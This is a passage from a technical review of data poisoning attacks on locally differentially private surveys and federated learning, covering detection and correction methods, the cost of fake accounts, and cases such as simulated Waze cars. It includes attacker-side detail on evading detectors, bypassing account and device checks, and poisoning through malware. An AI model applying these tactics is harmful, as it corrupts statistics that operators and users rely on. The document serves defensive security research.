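For a single target, Cao and colleagues use a weaker clue. An honest report is more likely to mark a popular item because some clients hold it, while a forged report marks it only as random filler. Popular items therefore appear slightly less often in reports that mark the target. The server compares the highest-ranked items in this way, picks the most suspicious one, and replaces its estimate with the share left over by the other items.

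With 10 per cent fake clients, the attacker still gained 9.5 points under OLH after correction, roughly what false data would have achieved. The reported gain before correction, 237 points, is probably a mistake. Cao and colleagues' formula gives about 32 points for one target, and 237 is close to what they would have measured for ten targets.

### Counting marks and votes

*Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy* proposes Diffstats, a faster way to find fake clients. Diffstats starts by counting the marks in each report. In an OUE survey of a million clients and 1,024 items at ε = 1, honest reports average about 276 marks, but only about 2.8 per cent of them have exactly 275. The standard attack puts 275 marks in every forged report. If 5 per cent of clients are fake, about 77,000 reports have 275 marks, compared with the 28,000 the server would expect if every client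 were honest.

To separate the fake clients from the honest ones in this group, the server finds the six items that the suspicious reports support most often. It then tries removing the clients whose reports support various combinations of these items, and chooses the removal that brings the remaining reports closest to the expected pattern.

The study measures success with the F1 score, which combines the share of fake clients that the server catches with the share of flagged clients that are fake. A perfect score is 1. Against the standard attack, Diffstats scored about 0.8 in most cases, compared with 0.3 for Cao and colleagues' method. If both methods caught every fake client, Diffstats would have wrongly removed one honest client for every two fake ones, and the older method nearly five for every fake one. With 5 per cent fake clients, Diffstats would have removed about 3 per cent of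 honest clients and the older method about 25 per cent.

Removing these honest clients can bias the result because they are the ones that happened to mark the suspicious items. The older method's poor score is hard to reconcile with Cao and colleagues' experiment, where the gain fell almost to zero, so the server must have removed very few honest clients. The older method's handling of smaller sets may explain the difference. At ε = 1, 53 per cent of honest OUE reports mark at least three of any ten items, so a server that treats any three targets marked together as proof of fraud will remove many honest clients.

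Diffstats took about two minutes on the million-client dataset, where the older method often exceeded the one-hour limit. It also detected attackers who marked only some of their targets. It does not work for kRR, where every report contains just one item. It was also less effective when the server assigned the hash functions or random signs, but assigning them already weakens the attack.

An attacker can defeat Diffstats by varying the number of marks as honest clients do. Diffstats scored zero against this method, which the study calls an adaptive pattern attack. For such cases, the study proposes abnormal statistics detection, which tests the estimates instead.

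The test works because forged rows add votes to the targets and take them from the other items. Suppose 50,000 fake clients in the million-client survey each mark four of ten targets and fill in the rest of the row at random. The targets gain about 630,000 votes in total, while the other 1,014 items lose about 570 each, so the total for all items does not change. Each of these losses is far smaller than the noise of about 1,900. The server therefore ignores every estimate too small to distinguish from zero and adds up the others. This discards most of the small losses but keeps the gains, so the sum can exceed the number of clients.

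With at least 5 per cent fake clients, the test classified 98 to 100 per cent of surveys correctly under the adaptive attack. With 1 per cent, it was no better than chance on the emoji dataset, which had the fewest clients and the longest list. More noise relative to the number of clients raises the cut-off, which also excludes more honest votes and gives the attacker more room to distort the result. For kRR, accuracy was at least 88 per cent in every setting.

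Each of these figures comes from only 20 attacked and 20 clean surveys, which is too few to rule out occasional false alarms. The test also cannot identify the fake clients. If it raises an alarm, the server can repeat the survey or try to repair the estimates.

### The price of blending in

A forged report has extra weight only because it differs statistically from honest ones, so an attacker who imitated them perfectly would do no better than by lying about the data. But real tests check only some features of the reports, and the attacker has to imitate only those. The attacker can vary the number of marks without weakening the attack, but must promote fewer targets in each report to keep the forged reports from having too many marks in common. The following table shows the effect in OUE at ε = 1 for an attacker who has ten targets and fills in the rest of each row at random.

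| What each fake client does | Votes for the ten targets together | Clients needed for the same effect |
|---|---|---|
| Always marks all ten | 31.6 | 1,000 |
| Always marks a random four | 12.7 | 2,500 |
| Always marks a random two | 6.3 | 5,000 |
| Lies about its data but randomises honestly | 1 | 31,600 |

The random filling must include the remaining targets. If the attacker marks only two targets and leaves the other eight blank, the ten targets together lose about three votes per report.

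A test can therefore be useful even if it never catches anyone. If it forces the attacker to mark four targets instead of ten, the attacker needs two and a half times as many accounts. To judge a test, a defender has to know how much an attacker can still gain while passing it and how many honest clients it excludes. A high detection rate against an attacker who ignores the test doesn't measure either of these.

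Some attacks are impossible to detect, as Cheu and colleagues' indistinguishable populations show. Zhao and colleagues add that false reports are harder to detect when reports are long. Even without privacy noise, an attacker can change a vector of d numbers by about √d times the usual variation in a single number without detection, because the ordinary variation across all d numbers adds up to about that much. With 10,000 numbers, the attacker can concentrate a change of about 100 times the usual variation in one direction.

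### Subtracting the attacker's share

If the server cannot find the malicious clients, it can try to subtract their combined effect. LDPRecover, a 2024 method that *Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy* tested, treats each estimate as a mixture:

observed = (1 − β) · genuine + β · malicious,

where β is the malicious share of clients. It divides the items into two groups according to their observed frequencies, then looks for genuine frequencies that fit the mixture, are not negative and add up to 100 per cent.

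The server observes only the left side of this equation. Suppose the clients use OUE at ε = 1, 2 per cent of honest clients hold an item, and 5 per cent of all clients are fake and always mark that item. The server's estimate is then about 17.7 per cent. If the server knows the malicious share and the target, it can subtract 15.8 points, rescale and recover the true 2 per cent. If it assumes a malicious share of 2.5 per cent, it gets about 10 per cent. If there was no attack and 17.7 per cent of clients really hold the item, the same correction wrongly lowers the estimate to 2 per cent.

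LDPGuard, also from 2024, uses two rounds of client reports to estimate the share of fake clients and their strategy, then corrects the result. The mitigation study describes this as potentially impractical and does not test LDPGuard. An attacker could behave differently in the second round, which is also why Wang and colleagues rejected running a shuffled survey twice. If the same clients report in both rounds, they have to add more noise to each report or accept weaker privacy overall.

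The study compared LDPRecover with methods that use no information about attacks, including Norm-Sub, the correction that range-query protocols use, and the study's own robust segment normalisation. This last method shifts only the low estimates, where noise could have produced negative values, and then rescales the whole list.

Against the adaptive attack on OUE, all three performed similarly on the synthetic data, and robust segment normalisation was better than LDPRecover on the two real datasets. All three require the estimates to be non-negative and add up to 100 per cent. The study suggests that most of the benefit comes from this requirement, in which case a detailed model of the attacker adds little.

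Cao and colleagues' normalisation reduced the attacker's gain the most, but partly by shrinking all large estimates. Its mean squared error stayed at about 10⁻⁴ whether there was much noise or little. For comparison, publishing zero for every item in the synthetic data would give an error of about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. The study recommends normalisation only where large errors are unavoidable, such as for kRR with a long list of items and a small ε.

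The best correction also depends on the statistic. Norm-Sub can help repair a list of frequencies, but it increased the attack's effect on the range queries discussed earlier.

### Does PEEL expose forged reports?

PEEL, from Shuai and colleagues, re-encodes each report so that tampering should show up as an inconsistency. The client does the re-encoding, which needs no heavy cryptography. For a report that names one of four items, it works as follows.

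1. The client writes its randomised report as a row with a single nonzero entry. If the report is C, the row is (0, 0, 1, 0).
2. It rescales the row to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which gives (−0.58, −0.58, 1.73, −0.58).
3. It multiplies the row by a known random matrix to compress it into three numbers. No information is lost because the four entries add up to zero.
4. The server reverses the compression and checks that the row has one large entry and three equal small ones of the opposite sign.

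A report that needs several nonzero entries, such as an OUE row, is first reduced to one randomly chosen entry.

An attacker can forge a report that fits a permitted pattern, because the permitted patterns include every item, with either sign. To promote C, the attacker can write down (0, 0, 1, 0) and follow the remaining steps. The result is identical to the message of an honest client whose randomiser produced C, so no check on that message can tell them apart. This contradicts Shuai and colleagues' argument that a forged report will not fit any permitted pattern, so the server will see an error when it reconstructs the row.

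The argument also assumes that forged rows lie outside the space of permitted rows. They cannot, because rescaling makes every row average zero, and the server can reconstruct any such row exactly. The attacker knows the matrix and can calculate a valid message, so the further argument that an attacker has zero probability of hitting another permitted pattern holds only for random changes.

The claim about rule poisoning has the same weakness. In the earlier example of a tampered yes/no survey, every client still sent a "yes" or "no", and PEEL would encode each answer correctly. Changing the privacy parameter changes how often each answer occurs, which the server cannot judge from a single report.

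PEEL can detect messages that someone altered after encoding, or that a client encoded with the wrong matrix. Shuai and colleagues report that it detected poisoning more accurately than four other defences in their experiments, but that result should hold only for attackers who damage the encoding. They estimate that it adds about 0.01 milliseconds of work per client. With 252 possible positions, the message takes about 2,000 bits, whereas a position and a sign would fit in nine.

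### Limiting each report in advance

Zhao and colleagues limit the damage any valid report can do, rather than trying to recognise malicious reports. Their protocol for clients with several items, mentioned earlier in connection with key-value data, requires new client software but no cryptographic proofs.

As in Cheu and colleagues' protocol, the server assigns each client a random row of signs and later multiplies the client's report by that row. Here the client produces its report by adding up the signs of its items, limiting the sum to a fixed range and then randomising it.

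Suppose each client holds 100 items. At ε = 1, a forged report could count as 216 honest votes for one target if the protocol allowed every sum from −100 to 100. If the client limits its sum to between −10 and 10, the server multiplies the estimates by about 1.46 to correct for the values cut off, and a forged report counts as about 32 votes. The limit also reduces the noise in honest reports, so the protection does not reduce accuracy. Without an attack, the protocol's error is of the same order as the error of the best existing methods.

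The guarantee covers every possible attack, including one designed with full knowledge of the protocol. If the attacker can choose which clients to corrupt after seeing the random rows, the limit on the total error rises only by a factor of √(ln n), or about 3.7 for a million clients. Zhao and colleagues tested each protocol against the strongest attack they could design for it. As the number of malicious clients increased, the error grew much more slowly in their protocol than in the others.

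The server still has to choose a maximum number of items per client. Clients with fewer items add dummies. If the maximum is too low, clients with more items have to leave some out, which biases the result. The guarantee assumes ε is around 1 or smaller. It also limits only the total error over all items, so one target can still receive the 32 votes in the example.

### How the methods compare

| Method | What the server must see | What it must know or assume | Error removed | Honest clients wrongly excluded | Against an adaptive attacker |
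|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Estimates | Nothing about the attack | Census gain cut from 118–272 points to 43–46 | None, but popular items shrink | Still reduces the gain; cannot change rankings |
| Shared marks | Individual reports | Protocol settings | Nearly all for OUE with three or more targets | Few in the original test, many in the 2025 one | Fails if each report supports only some targets |
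| Diffstats | Individual reports | Protocol settings | Votes from the clients it catches | About 3 per cent in the example above | Fails if the number of marks varies naturally |
| Abnormal statistics | Estimates and number of clients | Protocol settings | None; it only raises an alarm | None | Nearly always works at 5 per cent fake clients, often fails at 1 per cent |
| LDPRecover | Estimates | A model of the malicious share and its votes | Similar to Norm-Sub | None | No clear advantage over general corrections |
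| LDPGuard | Two rounds of reports | Similar behaviour in both rounds | Not tested in the 2025 study | Not tested in the 2025 study | The attacker can change strategy between rounds |
| PEEL | Individual encoded reports | The compression matrix | None if the forged report is valid | None if clients encode correctly | Fails if the attacker encodes correctly |
| Zhao and colleagues' protocol | Individual reports and their assigned rows | Maximum number of items per client | Limits the error instead of removing it | None | The limit holds for every attack |

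### When the server cannot read individual reports

Under secure aggregation, the server can still normalise the estimates, test whether the large ones add up to too much, or apply LDPRecover, since these methods need only totals. It cannot look for shared marks, use Diffstats or check PEEL's encoding. The test for a single target also fails, because it requires knowing which marks appear in the same report.

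Zhao and colleagues' protocol loses its main protection if the server sees only a sum, because the server must multiply each client's number by the row it assigned to that client. The clients could do the multiplication themselves, but a malicious client could then substitute a row that favours all its targets.

A shuffler hides who sent each report but may leave the report itself intact. If it does, the server can still find forged optimized unary encoding (OUE) reports that have too many 1s in common, and discard them without knowing who sent them. The server can't do this if clients split their answers into several unlinked messages.

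A protected program on the server could run any of these tests on individual reports without revealing them to the operator. But if that program also adds the noise, as in Murakami and colleagues' protocols, clients cannot forge randomised reports, so the tests would have only false data to look for.

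## How serious is the threat to a system in use?

In most experiments on counts, averages and ranges, between 1 and 10 per cent of clients are malicious. Whether an attacker could control that many clients depends mainly on how much each one costs. A fake account costs less than a dollar, but a server that checks the hardware may force the attacker to supply a real phone for each client.

### What 1 per cent costs

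*Data Poisoning Attacks to Locally Differentially Private Range Query Protocols* assumes that 5 to 20 per cent of clients are fake. To support this assumption, it cites prices of about $0.30 for a fake Facebook or X account and about $0.03 for a phone-verified Google account. At these prices, the 10,000 accounts needed to make up 1 per cent of a million clients would cost $3,000 or $300, and the 200,000 needed for 20 per cent would cost $60,000 or $6,000.

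The $0.03 comes from a study published in 2013, and it looks low. *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (Iatskiv, Grier and McCoy, 2014) describes a ten-month investigation that involved buying 4,695 phone-verified Google accounts. *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, a talk by Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues on the same investigation, gave prices of $0.085 to $0.50 per account. Every account in the first batch worked on delivery, but Google disabled 68 per cent of them within a month. At that rate, a buyer who wanted 10,000 working accounts after a month would have to start with about 31,000. Prices fell by 30 to 40 per cent while sellers could exploit free internet phone numbers, and recovered after Google restricted those numbers.

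The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) gives more recent prices for SMS verification, the step in which a platform texts a code to a new user's phone. Sellers with large banks of SIM cards receive the code on the buyer's behalf. In the researchers' tests with American Facebook accounts, this worked 21 per cent of the time with one large seller and over 90 per cent with another. Much of the difference came from the type of number, since platforms now block many of the cheap virtual ones.

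| Source of the price | What the attacker buys | Price each | Price of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Data Poisoning Attacks to Locally Differentially Private Range Query Protocols* | Facebook or X account | $0.30 | $3,000 |
| *Data Poisoning Attacks to Locally Differentially Private Range Query Protocols* | Phone-verified Google account | $0.03 | $300 |
| Thomas and colleagues | Phone-verified Google account | $0.085–0.50 | $850–5,000 |
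| University of Cambridge | SMS verification, UK | $0.10 | $1,000 |
| University of Cambridge | SMS verification, US | $0.26 | $2,600 |
| University of Cambridge | SMS verification, Japan | $4.93 | $49,300 |

The effect of a small share of fake clients depends on the protocol. The range-query paper says that attacks with 0.1 or 1 per cent fake clients have little effect. But in the earlier census example under kRR, 0.1 per cent, or 390 accounts, was enough to add about 5.4 points to the ten cities' combined estimate. At 30 cents each, those accounts would cost $117.

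The estimates for X mentioned earlier show that platforms fail to keep fake accounts out. But those accounts presumably belong to many owners with different aims, so they are not evidence that a single attacker could control such a share.

### From an account to a client

These calculations all treat an account as a client. In Google's word discovery, however, a client was a phone running Gboard, so someone who buys a Google account still needs a phone or something that passes for one.

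Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Ghost Riders*, showed how little hardware an attacker may need to pose as many clients if the server doesn't check the device. They attacked Waze, a navigation app that estimates traffic from its users' phones. One script registered 1,000 new accounts in a day. They first ran the app on emulators, programs that imitate a whole phone, but a laptop could run only ten at a time. At that rate, 10,000 virtual phones would have taken about 1,000 laptops. They then worked out which messages the app exchanged with its server and wrote a small program to send the same messages. A single server ran 1,000 of these virtual phones with 2 per cent of its processing power and 11 per cent of its memory.

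Wang and colleagues also explained how an attacker could get round the usual checks. Disposable numbers defeat text-message codes, paid workers solve the puzzles meant to stop bots, and generators produce plausible phone serial numbers. Recognising each phone by tiny flaws in its motion sensors became unreliable at around 100,000 devices. All these checks rely on evidence from the client side, which the attacker controls. Hardware attestation is harder to defeat. If it forced an attacker to use real phones, and second-hand ones cost $30 each, 10,000 clients would cost $300,000, compared with $3,000 for accounts at 30 cents each.

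The server can also choose its clients at random. Now Playing, for example, invited several hundred phones into each round. Suppose the server picks 500 phones from 100 million, of which an attacker controls 10,000. The attacker would have about a 5 per cent chance of getting at least one phone into a given round. To send 1 per cent of the reports on average, it would need to control a million phones.

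Random selection protects less well if the attacker's phones are eligible more often than honest ones. Now Playing invited only phones that were idle and charging, and an attacker can make a simulated phone report that it is both all day. If honest phones were eligible a quarter of the time, an attacker with 1 per cent of all phones would have almost 4 per cent of the eligible ones. The share of malicious phones also varies by chance, especially in small rounds. If 1 per cent of eligible phones were malicious, a round of 500 would contain five of them on average, but about 3 per cent of rounds would contain ten or more.

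Limiting how many reports each account can send affects the attacker's cost just as much. If each account could report 100 times, an attacker could send 10,000 reports from 100 accounts, for $30 instead of $3,000. Gboard's word discovery used each phone in only one round, so an attacker could not reuse phones from earlier rounds. An attacker would have needed 150,000 phones to control one per cent of the 15 million in its production run.

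### Simulated cars and a cart full of phones

There appears to be no public case of a poisoned federated analytics deployment. This is only weak reassurance, because many of these systems prevent anyone from inspecting individual reports, so a successful attack could go unnoticed. A company that discovered one would also have little reason to announce it.

The closest public examples come from navigation apps. Phones running these apps send locations and speeds rather than locally computed statistics, but the server also has to rely on reports it cannot check. Wang and colleagues tested their attack on Waze on empty roads at night and stopped if real users came near. A single slow virtual car could make Waze show a traffic jam when no other users were around. In the largest test, 1,000 virtual cars drove along a highway in rural Texas at 15 miles per hour. The jam appeared on the map after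 five minutes and stayed there for the rest of the hour-long test, although all the cars ran on one server with one internet address.

They also tested false reports that other cars contradicted, and inferred from the results that Waze gives extra weight to the larger group of cars. By their formula, three cars at 10 miles per hour and two at 30 produce an estimate of about 13, compared with a plain average of 18. With two slow cars and three fast ones, the estimate is about 27 instead of 22. The weighting therefore reduces the effect of false reports when honest drivers are in the majority and increases it when they are outnumbered.

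An attacker with a few cars can become the majority on a quiet road, even if Waze has 50 million users in total. Any statistic that a server breaks down by place, language or age has the same weakness. If only 2,000 of a million clients live in a town, 20 malicious clients make up about 1 per cent of the town's reports. The attack is easier still if the server lets clients state their own location, because the attacker can assign all its clients to the town.

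The artist Simon Weckert produced a similar false jam on Google Maps by pulling 99 real phones down a street in a handcart, which turned the street from green to red on the map. Gadgets 360 noted that he could have faked the video, since he had given few details at that point. According to Android Authority, he later told a German newspaper that every phone had its own SIM card and was using Maps for navigation. The jam showed only while the cart was moving along an otherwise empty street. If a car drove past at normal speed, the map returned to normal.

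Weckert poisoned the input. His phones ran the official app and presumably reported their true positions and speeds, but 99 phones moving at walking pace looked like 99 people stuck in cars. Hardware attestation would not have stopped him, because every phone and every app was genuine.

*Ghost Riders* used virtual cars for both kinds of poisoning. The emulators ran the official app on invented GPS positions, which is input poisoning. The later scripts sent reports directly, without the app, which is output poisoning. Each virtual car had the same influence either way, because the phones added no noise that Waze had to correct for. Forging the reports was worthwhile because one server could replace about 100 laptops.

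Wang and colleagues reported the problem to Google, which owns Waze, and say their work led to significant improvements, so the attack may no longer work as described. Their examples of real abuse include Uber drivers who invented rides to earn bonuses and Pokémon Go players who faked their positions.

### Unrealistic attackers in federated learning

Researchers in federated learning have argued for years about how many malicious clients to assume. They call input poisoning "data poisoning", because the client trains honestly on false examples, and output poisoning "model poisoning", because the client sends the server a falsified model update.

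*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) criticised attacks that required control of up to 25 per cent of clients and defences designed for up to 50 per cent. Gboard had about a billion installations, so 25 per cent would have meant 250 million phones. Two of the four authors worked at Google, including Daniel Ramage, who had helped to introduce the term "federated analytics". They therefore knew such systems well, though their employer had an interest in the conclusion.

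The tests for systems with very many devices covered data poisoning by 0.1 per cent of clients and model poisoning by 0.01 per cent. The server simply averaged the updates, without any defence. The table shows the accuracy of the trained model in per cent.

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning by 0.1% | Model poisoning by 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
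| CIFAR10 (small photographs) | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

Shejwalkar and colleagues concluded that even plain averaging is highly robust when the share of malicious clients is realistic. Earlier researchers had claimed that a single malicious client could stop it from producing a working model. One likely reason for the difference is that malicious clients seldom take part. If the server picks 50 clients per round and 0.01 per cent of all clients are malicious, it picks a malicious client about once every 200 rounds, and honest updates can repair the damage in between.

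Still, a loss of nine or ten points of accuracy would be serious for most products. A falsified update can also do much more damage than false data. On FEMNIST, model poisoning used a tenth as many clients as data poisoning but reduced accuracy five times as much.

Simple defences made a large difference. One, norm bounding, shrinks any update whose overall size exceeds a limit. With defences in place, each kind of poisoning reduced accuracy by less than 1 per cent in most settings, even when 1 per cent of clients were malicious. Capping how much data each client contributes was also very effective against data poisoning.

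Collaborations between organisations differ because a single dishonest hospital among ten makes up 10 per cent of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues found data poisoning completely ineffective here, even against plain averaging of model updates. They considered model poisoning unlikely because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their software. Their result on data poisoning does not extend to an average of reported numbers. If ten hospitals of equal weight each report a number between 0 and 100, one of them can shift the average by up to ten points by lying.

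### Newer tests and cheaper attackers

Later research has made comparisons fairer and attacks easier to carry out. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *SoK* that most studies test attacks and defences in isolation and under inconsistent conditions. Their benchmark, FLPoison, lets researchers compare 15 attacks and 17 defences under the same conditions.

Their classification covers cases that resemble the attacks on statistics. A client can alter its learning rate or the measure of error it tries to reduce, which is a form of rule poisoning. In a model replacement attack, a client multiplies its update by roughly the number of participants so that averaging doesn't dilute it. With 100 clients in a round, the update is about 100 times too large, much like the value from the phone that reported a billion minutes of screen time. A limit on update size stops this attack but not the mimic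 attack, in which malicious clients all copy one honest client's update. Each copy is a legitimate update, but together they give that client's data too much weight.

Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, dispute the idea that realistic attackers are weak. They argue that an attacker can simulate phones with Android emulators on a laptop instead of breaking into real ones. Their attack, PoisonedFL, needs no information about honest clients beyond the shared model, which the server sends to every participant.

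Earlier attacks partly cancelled themselves out because they could raise one of the model's parameters in one round and lower it in the next. In one test, an earlier attack that also used fake clients reversed direction on more than 35 per cent of the parameters from each round to the next. PoisonedFL picks a random direction for each parameter at the start and keeps to it. If each round moves a parameter by 0.001, 1,000 rounds in the same direction move it by 1, while 1,000 rounds in random directions typically move it by about 0.03. The attacker also watches how the shared model changes. If the model isn't moving in the chosen direction, the server is probably filtering out the false updates, so the attacker makes them smaller.

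Xie and colleagues report that this attack broke eight defences and in many cases reduced the model to random guessing. The experiment that motivated the design used one fake client for every five genuine ones, hundreds of times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues considered realistic. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether the server can keep fake clients out.

In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) doubt that fake clients would get past a server that verifies its clients. They also think it impractical to coordinate many compromised phones, because 20 per cent of a million clients is 200,000 devices, and constant communication between them could reveal the attack. In their attack, malware on each phone creates false updates from the phone's data and the shared models it receives, without contacting any other device. They report that it got past eight defences on six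 datasets.

This removes the need for communication during the attack, but the attacker still has to infect the phones. Mouri and colleagues describe a hypothetical malware attack of this kind on a system like Gboard. The malware campaigns they cite as precedents, such as the Android trojan Triada, show that attackers can secretly infect devices, but not that anyone has poisoned federated learning this way.

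Many attacks on statistics need even less coordination. To promote an item under kRR, the malware only has to send that item in every report. Steering an average to an exact value is harder without communication, because the attacker can no longer fix how many clients send each value. If each client chose its report at random, the attack would be no more precise than lying about the data.

### When training includes client-side noise

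*On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2025) studies training in which clients add noise to their updates. This is the part of federated learning closest to the attacks on private statistics. A malicious client reverses its training so that the model gets worse. The client still follows the privacy procedure in the input version of the attack but bypasses it in the output version.

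How much an attacker gains by falsifying the local computation depends on the protocol. In two of the three attacked protocols, an honest client limits the size of its gradients and adds random noise to them. Neither protocol explicitly limits the final update, so an attacker who skips both steps can send very large values.

The third protocol, LDP-FL, applies a form of stochastic rounding to each of the model's parameters. It allows only two values per parameter, and the server can discard anything else. A malicious client can skip the rounding and always send the value that suits it. By the protocol's formula, at ε = 1 this distorts the result about 2.2 times as much as running the protocol correctly on false data, the same advantage as in a survey of averages.

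The study reports that attacks designed to evade two common defences, Multi-Krum and trimmed mean, could significantly degrade the model. Some of these attacks assume the attacker can intercept honest clients' reports on the way to the server, which encryption should prevent. Others use only what is on the compromised device.

Wang and colleagues point out that a failed training run is hard to repeat, because the server can't ask clients to take part again once they have used up their privacy budget. A poisoned survey is hard to repeat for the same reason.

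### What carries over to a statistic

Estimates of how many phones an attacker can control in federated learning should also hold well for analytics, since Gboard runs both on the same kind of phone. An attacker who controls 0.01 per cent of a million clients has 100. In a kRR survey with 100 items and ε = 1, forged reports from those clients would raise one item's estimated frequency by about 0.6 percentage points, roughly one standard deviation of the noise in honest clients' reports. Under OUE, they would raise it by 0.03 points, which the noise would hide. An operator who expects attackers to control this few clients can therefore remove most of the danger to a single item by choosing a suitable protocol.

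The simplest defences also have counterparts in analytics. A cap on each client's training data resembles Gboard's limit of sixty items per phone, and norm bounding resembles a range check. But neither stops a client from sending a permitted report without the required randomness. The good results for norm bounding came from training without client-side noise, so they are weak evidence of how well it would protect surveys that use such noise.

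The accuracy figures are harder to apply to statistics because a model is much easier to test. A server can try a model on examples with known answers, notice that it has got worse and return to an earlier version. Xie and colleagues expect people would eventually abandon a model as badly damaged as theirs. The server usually has no known answer to check a statistic against. For example, Google used phones to find words missing from its dictionary because it had no other list of them.

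Using a statistic can sometimes partly test whether it was poisoned. Song recognition improved after Google revised the Now Playing databases, and a thoroughly poisoned list of songs would probably have made it worse. This test would not have detected two or three falsely promoted songs.

Training also takes many rounds. Honest updates can undo the damage from one bad round, so the attacker has to keep attacking, but it can watch the model and adjust its approach. In a survey that runs once, the attacker gets one attempt and no feedback, but honest clients have no later round in which to correct the result.

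Some analytics systems fall between the two. A search that builds words letter by letter also runs in rounds, but honest clients cannot restore a prefix that the server has dropped. A weekly popularity list gives an attacker regular feedback, as a shared model does. But if the server computes each list afresh, the false votes do not accumulate, and the attacker has to send them again for every list.
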